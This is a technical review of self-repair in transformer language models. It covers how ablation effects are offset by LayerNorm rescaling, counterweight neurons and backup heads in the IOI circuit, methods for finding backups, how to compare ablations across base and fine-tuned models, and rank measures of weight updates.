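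*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) describes a mechanism for part of the backup behaviour in the IOI circuit. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, lowers the score of whatever token the model is already predicting. Ablating the name movers makes the model predict the right name less strongly, so head 10.7 suppresses that name less, which offsets part of the ablation's effect.

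All of this evidence came from narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had removed entire layers. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary training text. They ran Pythia-1B, an open model, on 1 million tokens from The Pile, its training dataset. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token. They repeated the measurement in six other models, up to Llama-7B, for the 2% of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect.

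Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete. It also varied so much between tokens that a head's average gives little information about any one prediction. Sometimes the response was larger than the head's original contribution, and the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 in Pythia-410M, Rushing and Nanda found no clear correlation between the direct effect and the change in the logit, even though the direct effect was substantial. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation or to follow simple rules.

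### Repair by rescaling

Some heads showed self-repair even though no attention head or MLP came after them. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP of each layer in parallel, so a head in the last layer feeds only the final LayerNorm. LayerNorm divides the residual stream by $S$, which is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation that shortens the stream reduces $S$ to $S'$, which enlarges everything that remains.

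Let $\ell$ be the clean logit and $\Delta d$ the change in the head's direct contribution, measured with the original $S$. After the ablation the logit is $(S/S')(\ell+\Delta d)$, so it changes by

$$\Delta\ell=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

Suppose the clean logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds $0.02\times15=0.30$ and the ablation removes $1.02\times0.5=0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5 because the 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss.

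Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on another text, on 99% when they replaced it with the average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer usually points in the same direction as much of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm. Choosing such tokens therefore exaggerates the effect.

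Their estimate that LayerNorm accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair is rough. They divided the repair due to LayerNorm by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair, and capped each ratio between 0 and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They present the result as a sign that LayerNorm matters, not as a precise share. Researchers can remove the LayerNorm part of the repair by holding $S$ at its clean value during the ablation.

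### Neurons that stop erasing

Rushing and Nanda traced another part of the repair to individual MLP neurons, through an effect they call anti-erasure. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head's output, subtracts 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. If the head is removed, the neuron stops subtracting, and the logit falls by only 0.3 even though the head's direct effect was 1.0.

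A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, one neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer compensated for at least 10% of head 30.8's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible varied with the prompt. When they ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons made small changes that largely cancelled out, so a short list of compensating neurons doesn't fully describe what the layer did.

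### Treating an ablation as a dose

Anti-erasure makes it unclear whether a network reacts to damage at all. The neuron in the example follows the same rule before and after the ablation, and only its input changes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair in general works this way. A single ablation can't test this because it gives only one measurement, and a component that switches on when a signal disappears can end up at the same value as one that responds in proportion to the signal. To distinguish them, a researcher has to remove the signal gradually.

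Ahmad and colleagues did this in instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one, worded identically except for one attribute. The score, called the verdict margin, was the average logit of the correct verdict's tokens minus that of the wrong verdict's tokens.

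In each model, they identified a core of one or two MLP neurons that carry much of the verdict. Giving the core the activations it would have on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin. Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on the current prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. If a researcher fixes the neuron at the value $v$, the dose $\lambda$ is

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\qquad \Delta=a'-a$$

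A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The name "dose" is slightly confusing, since the strongest signal for the right verdict has the highest dose and no intervention is a dose of +1. The common kinds of ablation are all choices of $v$, and they give very different doses.

| Replacement value | Dose | What happens to the signal |
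|---|---|---|
| The midpoint $m$ | 0 | The difference between the two prompts disappears. |
| Zero | $2m/\Delta$ | The result depends on the neuron's usual activations. |
| The average over a balanced data set | About 0 on average | Pairs with a small $\Delta$ can receive large doses, up to 5.1 in size in these experiments. |
| The value on a random prompt from the same task | Usually near +1 or −1 | The signal either stays almost unchanged or reverses. |

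With random replacement, the dose can therefore average 0 even if hardly any single run receives a dose of 0. This would make self-repair look noisy even in a network whose later components follow a fixed rule. It may explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda saw when they used replacements from unrelated text, though nobody has measured the doses in their experiments.

### Counterweights and relays

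The next step was to measure how a later unit responds to each dose. The units were mostly MLP neurons, along with some directions inside attention heads and MLPs. Ahmad and colleagues fixed the core at a dose, recorded the verdict margin, and ran the model again with the later unit set to the value it takes on the partner prompt. They gave the partner run the mirror-image dose, so that both prompts kept the same share of their signal. The unit's contribution $E$ is the amount of margin lost in this swap. A negative value means that the unit was working against the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

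$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no difference between the prompts, and $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. Units with a negative $\gamma$ are counterweights, which contribute more as the core's signal falls, while units with a positive $\gamma$ are relays, which pass the signal on and contribute less as it falls.

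The strongest counterweight in Qwen is neuron 13033 in layer 27, with an own term of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16. The line predicts a contribution of $-1.79-1.16=-2.95$ in the intact model, close to the measured value of about −2.87. At dose 0 the predicted contribution is −1.79, so the neuron opposes the verdict by 1.16 less than before. A researcher who ablated the core would record this increase in the neuron's contribution as self-repair, but the neuron was already opposing the verdict in the intact model, and its contribution can rise without any mechanism that detects the missing core.

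Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½, where they explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

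That is good evidence for a smooth response, but weaker evidence for a straight line. The new doses lay between the old ones, and interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted the results at the new doses better than the fitted lines did. The curvature was small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors. The line fails outside the range from −1 to +1. For Qwen's neuron 13033, it predicts a contribution of +6.3 at dose −7, where the measured values were +4.1 on true statements and +4.7 on false ones.

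The weights partly indicate which units respond most. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes with the directions that each later unit reads. The closer the match, the larger the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. The match doesn't indicate the slope's sign. It also correlates about as well with the unit's contribution in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

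### The test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues selected their units because the words those units promote or suppress concern truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about networks in general. The IOI circuit is a fairer test because Wang and colleagues had already identified its heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and varied the dose on 300 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped.

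Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights. They included five of the backup name movers and head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, whose slope of −0.89 was seven times the next largest. Two more backup heads barely responded. The tenth, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, but controlling head 10.7 along with the core made the response nearly straight. Head 11.10 apparently receives much of the core's signal through head 10.7.

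For the backup heads, a negative slope means that they respond gradually to the core even in the intact model. They still act as backups, because their contribution rises steadily as the name movers weaken and makes up for part of the loss.

### One mechanism or several

The two accounts agree more than their conclusions suggest. Copy suppression and anti-erasure both fit the dose law easily. The neuron that subtracts 0.7 of whatever an earlier head writes will subtract proportionally less as the head writes less. Ahmad and colleagues showed that this opposition exists before the ablation, which earlier experiments could not establish.

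Rescaling is harder to fit into a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues checked whether it could explain their results in three of the four models. If an intervention multiplies everything in the residual stream by $g$, a unit's initial contribution $E_0$ changes by $(g-1)E_0$ from rescaling alone. For Qwen's neuron 13033 on true statements at the most extreme dose, $g$ was 0.890 and $E_0$ was −2.86, so rescaling explains $(0.890-1)\times(-2.86)\approx0.31$ of a total change of 6.94, or 4.5%, the highest share among the cases they examined. The neuron's contribution also changed from negative to positive, which rescaling can't cause.

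The 4.5% is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's activation with one for the opposite verdict, which can lengthen the residual stream, whereas deleting a component usually shortens it. They state that their bound does not apply to deletions. When a head in the last layer of a Pythia model shows self-repair, no later neuron can act as a counterweight, so rescaling by normalisation must be responsible. Ahmad and colleagues' claim that self-repair has one explanation is therefore too broad for ablation experiments in general. More plausibly, a large part of the repair by later heads and neurons is a steady response of the kind they describe, and normalisation adds to it.

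The evidence is also narrow because, apart from the IOI test, it comes from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. The attention layer whose effect grew in McGrath and colleagues' experiment could contain some of these components, but nobody has applied the dose method to the model used in that experiment.

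### Comparing ablation effects across two models

Differences in self-repair can be mistaken for differences in a component when researchers ablate it in both a base model and its fine-tuned version. Suppose the component has a direct effect of 2.0 on the score in both models, but later components compensate for 25% of that effect in the base model and 75% in the tuned one. Ablation then lowers the score by 1.5 in the base model and by 0.5 in the tuned model. A researcher who looks only at these drops would conclude that fine-tuning made the component a third as important, when its direct effect is the same and the later components compensate more.

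With $d_i$ for the direct effect in model $i$ and $\rho_i$ for the fraction repaired, the drop after ablation is $T_i=(1-\rho_i)\,d_i$. The difference between the two drops splits exactly into two parts:

$$T_1-T_0=(1-\bar\rho)(d_1-d_0)-\bar d\,(\rho_1-\rho_0)$$

where the bars denote averages over the two models. In the example, the part from the component is $0.5\times0=0$ and the part from repair is $-2.0\times0.5=-1.0$, which accounts for the whole difference.

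A change in repair can also hide a real change in a component's direct effect. If fine-tuning doubles the direct effect from 1.0 to 2.0 while repair rises from 25% to 62.5%, ablation lowers the score by 0.75 in both models, so the component would look unchanged.

The amount of repair differs between real models of the same lineage. Ahmad and colleagues repeated their experiment on the base versions of their four models, using prompts that both versions answered correctly. The same counterweights responded in both versions, but to different degrees. For the three pairs with reported shares, the table gives the counterweights' contribution as a share of the margin that the intervention removed.

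| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

These shares can't go directly into the formula above, because they divide by the margin lost instead of the direct effect and include doses beyond the natural range. They also cover only the selected units. Still, they make it a poor default assumption that a base model and its tuned version repair equally. The order of the two models is often reversed in absolute terms. For example, Mistral's tuned counterweights contributed more than its base ones, but the tuned model's whole verdict margin was about seven times as large.

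Rescaling can also create an apparent difference between two models. The first term in the LayerNorm formula is proportional to the clean logit, so the same change in length produces twice as much recovery in a model that gives the right answer a logit of 20 as in one that gives it 10. Fine-tuning that only made the model more confident would then appear to have made its heads less important.

Swapping the component's output between the models avoids part of the problem. If the output is identical in both models, the swap triggers no repair and correctly gives zero. But if the output differs, repair can also shrink the measured effect of the swap. Suppose the component's direct effect rises from 2.0 in the base model to 3.0 in the tuned model, and each model repairs a fixed fraction of any change, 25% in the base model and 75% in the tuned model. Putting the tuned output into the base model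 then raises the score by 0.75, while putting the base output into the tuned model lowers it by 0.25. The interaction is therefore −0.5, which comes entirely from the difference in repair.

### When zero is a different dose in each model

Ablations in two models can also differ before any repair takes place. Take a neuron whose activations on a pair of prompts are 3 and 1 in the base model, and 3 and −1 in the tuned model. A researcher sets it to zero on the prompt where it is 3. The doses are

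$$\lambda_{\text{base}}=\frac{2(2-0)}{1-3}=-2,\qquad \lambda_{\text{tuned}}=\frac{2(1-0)}{-1-3}=-0.5$$

Ablation lowers the activation from 3 to 0 in both models. In the base model, the partner's value is 1, so ablation moves the activation past it and more than reverses the signal that distinguishes the prompts. In the tuned model, the partner's value is −1, so ablation moves the activation only three quarters of the way there.

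Suppose a later neuron has a slope of −1 in both models. Zero ablation changes its contribution by $-1\times(\lambda-1)$ relative to the intact model, which is +3 in the base model and +1.5 in the tuned one. The base model would seem to show twice as much self-repair, although the two neurons follow the same law. The +3 is also doubtful, because a dose of −2 is outside the range where the law held. The problem is worse on the partner prompt, where zero is a dose of +2 in the base model, so ablation strengthens the signal instead of removing it.

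Setting the neuron to its own midpoint in each model, 2 in the base model and 1 in the tuned one, gives a dose of 0 in both. This completely removes the distinction between the prompts and keeps the activation within its normal range. It measures only the effect of that distinction, so a researcher who wants to know what the neuron contributes on all prompts needs a different contrast. Although the dose is the same in both models, the activation changes by 1 in the base model and by 2 in the tuned one, because the neuron carries a stronger signal there.

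It is therefore worth reporting the component's direct effect in each model, its total effect at a matched dose, and its total effect at that dose with the normalisation held at its clean value. If the direct effects differ between the models, the component's output or the output matrix applied to it has changed. If the direct effects agree but the total effects still differ with the normalisation fixed, the cause is in the later components, and the researcher needs to find out which of them respond.

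## Finding the components that take over

An ablation can show that later components compensated for part of the damage without showing which ones. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, and negative name mover 10.7 began to raise the correct name's score. They identified the heads that compensated by measuring every head's influence on the answer again after the knockout.

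To recognise these heads, Wang and colleagues had to know which direction in the residual stream separates the two names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed a version of the search that doesn't need this direction. The researcher supplies a primary set, meaning the components that normally produce the behaviour, and then takes these steps:

1. Ablate every other component on its own in the intact model and record how much the output changes.
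2. Ablate the whole primary set.
3. With the primary set still ablated, ablate every other component again, one at a time.
4. Rank the components by how much their effect grew between steps 1 and 3.
5. Ablate the primary set once more while freezing the top candidates at their intact outputs. If the behaviour gets worse, their response was repairing it.

Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits and $z_A$ the logits after ablating a set $A$. A component $u$ has the effect $\delta_u=z_0-z_{\{u\}}$ in the intact model and $\delta_{u|S}=z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}$ once the primary set $S$ is gone. The conditional co-ablation score is the growth in the size of this effect:

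$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta_u),\qquad \mathcal{E}(v)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t p_t\,(v_t-\bar v)^2\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the intact model's probability for token $t$, and $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities. $\mathcal{E}$ is therefore the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by token probability. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the score. Because of the subtraction, a component that matters equally in both states scores zero, however important it is.

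### Why a backup can look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove with a small example that measurements of single components in the intact model may be unable to identify a backup. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone. A backup $b$ and an irrelevant component $n$ both have an activation of 1, and the logits are

$$z=z_{\text{base}}+\big[q+(1-q)\,a_b\big]\,w$$

where $a_b$ is the backup's activation and $w$ is the contribution that produces the behaviour. With $q=1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. Ablating $b$ changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is $(1-q)w=0$. The irrelevant component doesn't appear in the formula, so its ablation effect and gradient are also zero. Any score computed from a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must rate the two equally. With $q=0$, the bracket equals $a_b$, so ablating $b$ removes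 $w$ while ablating $n$ still does nothing.

The proof shows that such a network can exist, and it covers only methods that score components one at a time. It doesn't rule out finding backups in an intact model by comparing components with each other or by reading the weights.

A second proof shows that the change in a component's effect, $\delta_{u|S}-\delta_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with the primary set. With three primaries, a component has seven interactions: one with each primary, one with each pair and one with all three. The search measures only their sum, so it doesn't identify which primary a component backs up, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

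### Recovering the backup name movers

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit. They used one sentence template and removed heads by setting their outputs to zero. The intact model's margin, the logit difference between the two names, was 2.57. The table compares the drop in margin from removing heads jointly to the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

| Heads removed | Sum of single-head drops | Drop when removed together |
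|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing only one group does little damage, but removing both does nearly twice the total damage from removing each head alone. For a random set of heads of the same size, the effect of removing them together was roughly the sum of their individual effects.

The search then ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set. Gong and colleagues measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of their standard intact-model methods, a gradient estimate. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their intact effect, gave 0.758. Despite the high AUC of conditional co-ablation, its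 first eight heads included only four of the eight backups, and its first twenty included about six.

The result depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of only 0.40. Rescaling by normalisation doesn't explain the result, since holding the normalisation scale at its value in the intact model raised the AUC to 0.983.

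The test is partly circular because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by their response to the same removal. Gong and colleagues therefore used the intact model alone to build a second list, of heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. On this list, the search had an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Choosing heads that contribute little puts single ablation at a disadvantage, but the result shows that the search can find backups that were not identified by their response to the removal.

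Some comparisons within the intact model also worked well. Ranking heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93. Ranking them by their attention to the right name gave 0.96, but that ranking requires first working out what the circuit does.

### Freezing the candidates

A large effect after the removal doesn't prove that a component is repairing anything. Its ordinary contribution may simply matter more in a damaged model. Freezing keeps that ordinary contribution and blocks only the response to the removal. With $m$ for the margin, the repair that a component carries is

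$$\text{repair}(u\mid S)=m(\text{ablate }S)-m(\text{ablate }S,\ \text{freeze }u)$$

Backup head 10.6, for example, directly contributes 0.07 to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are gone. Ablating it as well would remove the full 0.21, while freezing it at its intact value would remove only the 0.14 increase.

Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the results for random heads varied widely. The selected heads therefore contribute to the repair. But a larger drop doesn't mean a better selection, since freezing eight heads chosen by the gradient estimate lowered the margin by 1.36, and none of those were known backups.

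To test completeness, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without backups, then compared how much the margin dropped in each. The drops differed by 0.47. Adding the eight selected heads to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24, while adding the known backups instead reduced it to 0.30. Adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal reduced it the most, to 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at finding the backups. A close match between the drops is therefore weak evidence that the circuit contains the right heads.

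A stricter comparison is between removing the name movers with the selected heads and removing them with the known backups. The resulting margins differed by an average of 0.99, compared with 1.24 when random heads replaced the selected ones, so the selected set reproduces the backups' role only roughly. It did better on the probabilities of all next tokens, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads.

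### Other tasks and other models

The score poorly predicted how much a single head contributed to repair. Gong and colleagues compared the two in GPT-2 small for four kinds of primary heads, with three prompt forms for each kind. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only 0.12.

They also applied the method to eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the primary set was each model's four strongest induction heads. In all eight models, removing these four heads along with the ten highest-scoring other heads did more damage than removing them along with ten random heads. The average ratio, weighted by model family, was 6.7, but it falls to about 3.6 without Qwen2.5-7B, whose ratio was 22.5.

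These results don't show that the ten heads are backups, because removing any heads that are important for the task would also do more damage than removing random ones. Ranking heads by single ablation in the intact model did better than conditional co-ablation in three of the eight models, and the gradient estimate did slightly better on average, at 6.9. Nobody has a list of known backups for these models, and Gong and colleagues did not report freezing tests on them. For IOI outside the GPT-2 family, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) found measurable interactions in only three of five test cases in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

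### Dormant backups or released opposition

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant heads that become active when the primary set fails. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that ablation only releases opposition that was already there. The two accounts differ on whether a component opposes the answer before ablation, and whether it responds gradually or only past a threshold.

Freezing can't settle the first disagreement. Suppose a backup's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.7, while an opposing head's contribution rises from −1.0 to −0.4. Freezing either one removes the same 0.6 increase. The conditional co-ablation score distinguishes them because it depends on the squared size of the effect. If we simplify the score to the change in squared contribution, the backup gets $0.49-0.01=0.48$ and the opposing head gets $0.16-1.00=-0.84$. The search therefore ranks heads whose opposition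 weakens near the bottom, even when they repair as much as backups do, which may be one reason the score correlates weakly with repair.

Both kinds of repair seem to occur in the IOI circuit. After Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, the eight backups' total direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The total for the other 133 heads rose slightly more, from −0.77 to +0.39, so the known backups account for about half of the heads' compensation. "Released opposition" doesn't describe the backups well as a group, because their total contribution was already positive in the intact model.

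In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure the two kinds separately by splitting the repair exactly into the change in copy-suppression heads (heads like 10.7), the change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. When they removed the ten heads that contribute most to the right name in GPT-2 XL, the other components restored 0.97 logits. Of these, 0.32 logits came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from other heads and MLPs, and about 0.14 from normalisation. The 0.51 could include some released opposition, because any component outside the copy-suppression group counts towards it.

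The balance also varies with model size. In the Pythia family, Gupta and colleagues compared removals that took away 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The 410-million-parameter model restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model restored only about 0.12. Before any removal, suppression was 1.1 logits in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had much less suppression for a removal to lift.

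Weakening the primary set in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues did with their core neurons, would help resolve the second disagreement. A dormant component should stay flat at first and then rise, while one with a standing response should change from the first step. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs by 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, ablating a backup caused average drops of 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, respectively. These almost equal increases fit a gradual response, although averaging over eight heads could hide thresholds that differ between heads.

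Head 10.6 would be a good test case. It was one of two backups that stayed flat when Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, but its direct contribution tripled when Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers. The experiments also differ in how they changed the signal and in whether they measured total or direct effects. Weakening all three name movers in small steps and measuring head 10.6's total and direct effects on each prompt would show whether it has a threshold.

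### Running the search in both models of a pair

Running the same search on a base model and its fine-tuned version could show whether fine-tuning changed the primary set, the backups or how strongly the backups respond. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, so the procedure below is an untested extension of the method.

There is evidence that fine-tuning can turn a backup component into a primary one. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution had grown from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger. When they ablated the same groups of heads in both models, they found larger drops in the fine-tuned one. But the fine-tuned model's logit difference had also risen to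 11.56, about three times the original's, so the larger drops don't show that it depended more on these heads.

Fine-tuning can also change what a component does before any component is removed. Ahmad and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B with its instruction-tuned version and found two neurons that clearly pushed the tuned model away from the right verdict but had only a weak effect in the base model.

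A researcher would first identify the primary set in each model, $S_0$ in the base model and $S_1$ in the tuned one, then run the search in both models with each set. Head 10.10 shows why both sets are necessary. Removing only the three original name movers from the tuned model would leave 10.10 performing their function. Its effect might grow less than it did in the base model, because it already had an effect before the removal, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that training had eliminated a backup. Removing 10.10 as well would show whether other heads now back up all four.

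The raw scores are not comparable between the models, because each score uses its own model's probabilities. If only two answers are possible and the right one has probability $p$, a change $c$ in their logit difference has size $\mathcal{E}=p(1-p)\,c^2$. At a logit difference of 3.56, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.027. At 11.56 it is about 0.00001, so the same change would score nearly 3,000 times lower in the tuned model. Researchers can compare the rankings, but to compare strengths they should use the repair from the freezing test as a share of what the removal took away:

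$$c_i(u)=\frac{\text{repair}_i(u\mid S)}{D_i(S)}$$

where $D_i(S)$ is the primary set's direct contribution to the margin in model $i$. Suppose the primary heads contribute 2.0 in the base model, where a backup restores 0.5, and 6.0 in the tuned model, where it restores 0.9. The repair has grown, but its share has fallen from 25% to 15%. The researcher can then put the backup's base weights into the tuned model and repeat the freezing test. If the share returns to 25%, changes in the backup's own weights probably explain the difference.

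Searching attention heads takes little compute. One search over $n$ candidates takes $2n+2$ evaluations of the prompt set and needs no gradients. With 48 prompts on a single GPU, it took 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Searching two models with two primary sets each would take about three times as long as one search, because both sets in a model can share the same intact measurements. Searching individual neurons would take hundreds of times longer. A faster method is to take the difference between gradient estimates made before and after the removal. It needs one forward and one backward pass in each state and reached an AUC of 0.911 on IOI, but the researcher has to specify the right answer.

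Choosing the primary set is harder. The method doesn't find this set, and Gong and colleagues treat finding it as a separate problem. An incomplete set can still work, as removing just one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Including unrelated heads does more harm, and adding four lowered the AUC to 0.74. A few well-supported components are therefore a better starting point than a long list of possible ones. If fine-tuning introduced the behaviour, the base model may have no primary set for it. The search can then find the tuned model's backups, but it can't show how their response changed.

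## Measuring how widely a difference is spread

A search for backups has to start from a few primary components, but some differences between models are spread over hundreds of components that each contribute a little. It therefore helps to measure the spread before trying to locate the difference. The usual measures can give very different results for the same pair of models.

### From a recovery curve to a single number

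The most direct measure is a curve. A researcher ranks the components by their individual contributions, swaps the top $k$ of them together, and plots the fraction of the gap this restores, $R(S_k)$, against $k$. The curve rises steeply if a few components account for the difference and slowly if many do. A common summary is the number of components needed to restore 90% of the gap:

$$k_{90}=\min\{k : R(S_k)\geq 0.9\}$$

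The effective number of components uses only the individual contributions $c_i$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)^2}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

For $n$ equal contributions it gives $n$, and it approaches 1 as one component comes to dominate.

Suppose one component contributes 0.5 of the gap, fifty others contribute 0.01 each, and the effects add. The contributions sum to 1 and their squares sum to $0.25+50\times0.0001=0.255$, so the effective number is $1/0.255\approx3.9$. But reaching 90% of the gap takes 41 components, the large one and 40 of the small ones. The two numbers differ because squaring gives small contributions very little weight. The fifty small components supply half of the gap but only 2% of the sum of squares. Swapping only the top four components, as the 3.9 might suggest, would restore just 53% of the gap.

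### Counting directions inside a weight change

The same problem arises inside a single weight matrix. Let $\Delta W$ be the change fine-tuning made to the matrix. A singular value decomposition splits $\Delta W$ into directions with strengths $\sigma_1\geq\sigma_2\geq\dots$, and the rank is the number of directions with nonzero strength. Real updates nearly always have full rank, so researchers use softer measures. The energy of an update is the sum of its squared entries, and $p_i=\sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ is the share of that energy in direction $i$.

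*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compares five such measures. The table gives their values for the example above, treating the 51 contributions as energy shares. The last two columns give the paper's averages, as percentages of the maximum rank, for an instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5-0.5B and for the difference between two random initialisations of the model.

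| Measure | Formula | Example | Real update | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of $\sigma_i\geq0.01\,\sigma_1$ | 51 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Entropy effective rank | $\prod_i q_i^{-q_i}$, where $q_i$ is direction $i$'s share of the total strength | 45 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | smallest $k$ with $p_1+\dots+p_k\geq0.9$ | 41 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Participation ratio | $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ | 3.9 | 38.1% | 75.4% |
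| Stable rank | $1/p_1$ | 2 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The participation ratio is the effective number of components under another name, since the shares sum to 1.

The update's threshold count is 97.3%, only 2% below the value for noise, while its stable rank is 9.7%, which is 78% below. Both measurements are correct, because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. Without the random column for comparison, the threshold count would suggest a change spread over nearly everything, and the stable rank would suggest a highly concentrated one. Even noise has a low stable rank. For a random matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it is about $mn/(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)^2$, which is a quarter of the maximum if the matrix is square.

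A stable rank far below that of noise doesn't show that training stored a particular skill in a few directions. When Altaf fine-tuned the same model on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, the stable ranks were 9.3% and 9.4%, almost the same as for instructions. Articles with their words in scrambled order gave the most concentrated update, at 4.2%. Preference training gave 5.3% with real labels and 5.5% with half of the labels swapped at random, although only the model trained on real labels learned to prefer the better answers. Altaf's training runs used models with at most half a billion parameters, but thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters showed the same combination of strong directions and a long tail.

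A low stable rank doesn't establish that two models share a lineage. The published instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B turned out to be unrelated to the main published version of its base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.00 between their weights. The difference between the two had a stable rank of 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for the difference between the instruction-tuned model and what appears to be its true base.

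Measuring the full matrix $W$ before and after training reveals even less than measuring $\Delta W$. Altaf added a random update to Qwen3-0.6B that was the same size as the model's real post-training update. The effective rank of the weights changed by 0.5%, while accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 59.5% to about 4%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and produced a working assistant.

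### What negative contributions and interactions do

Suppose we add two more components to the example, one contributing 0.4 and the other −0.4. The total is still 1, but the two largest components now reach 0.9 together, so $k_{90}$ falls from 41 to 2. The curve then rises to 1.4 and returns to 1 only when the negative component is also swapped. The effective number falls from 3.9 to 1.7 because the sum stays the same while the sum of squares grows. Taking absolute values first would raise it to 5.6. For two components contributing 1.5 and −0.5, the signed formula gives an effective number of 0.4, less than one component.

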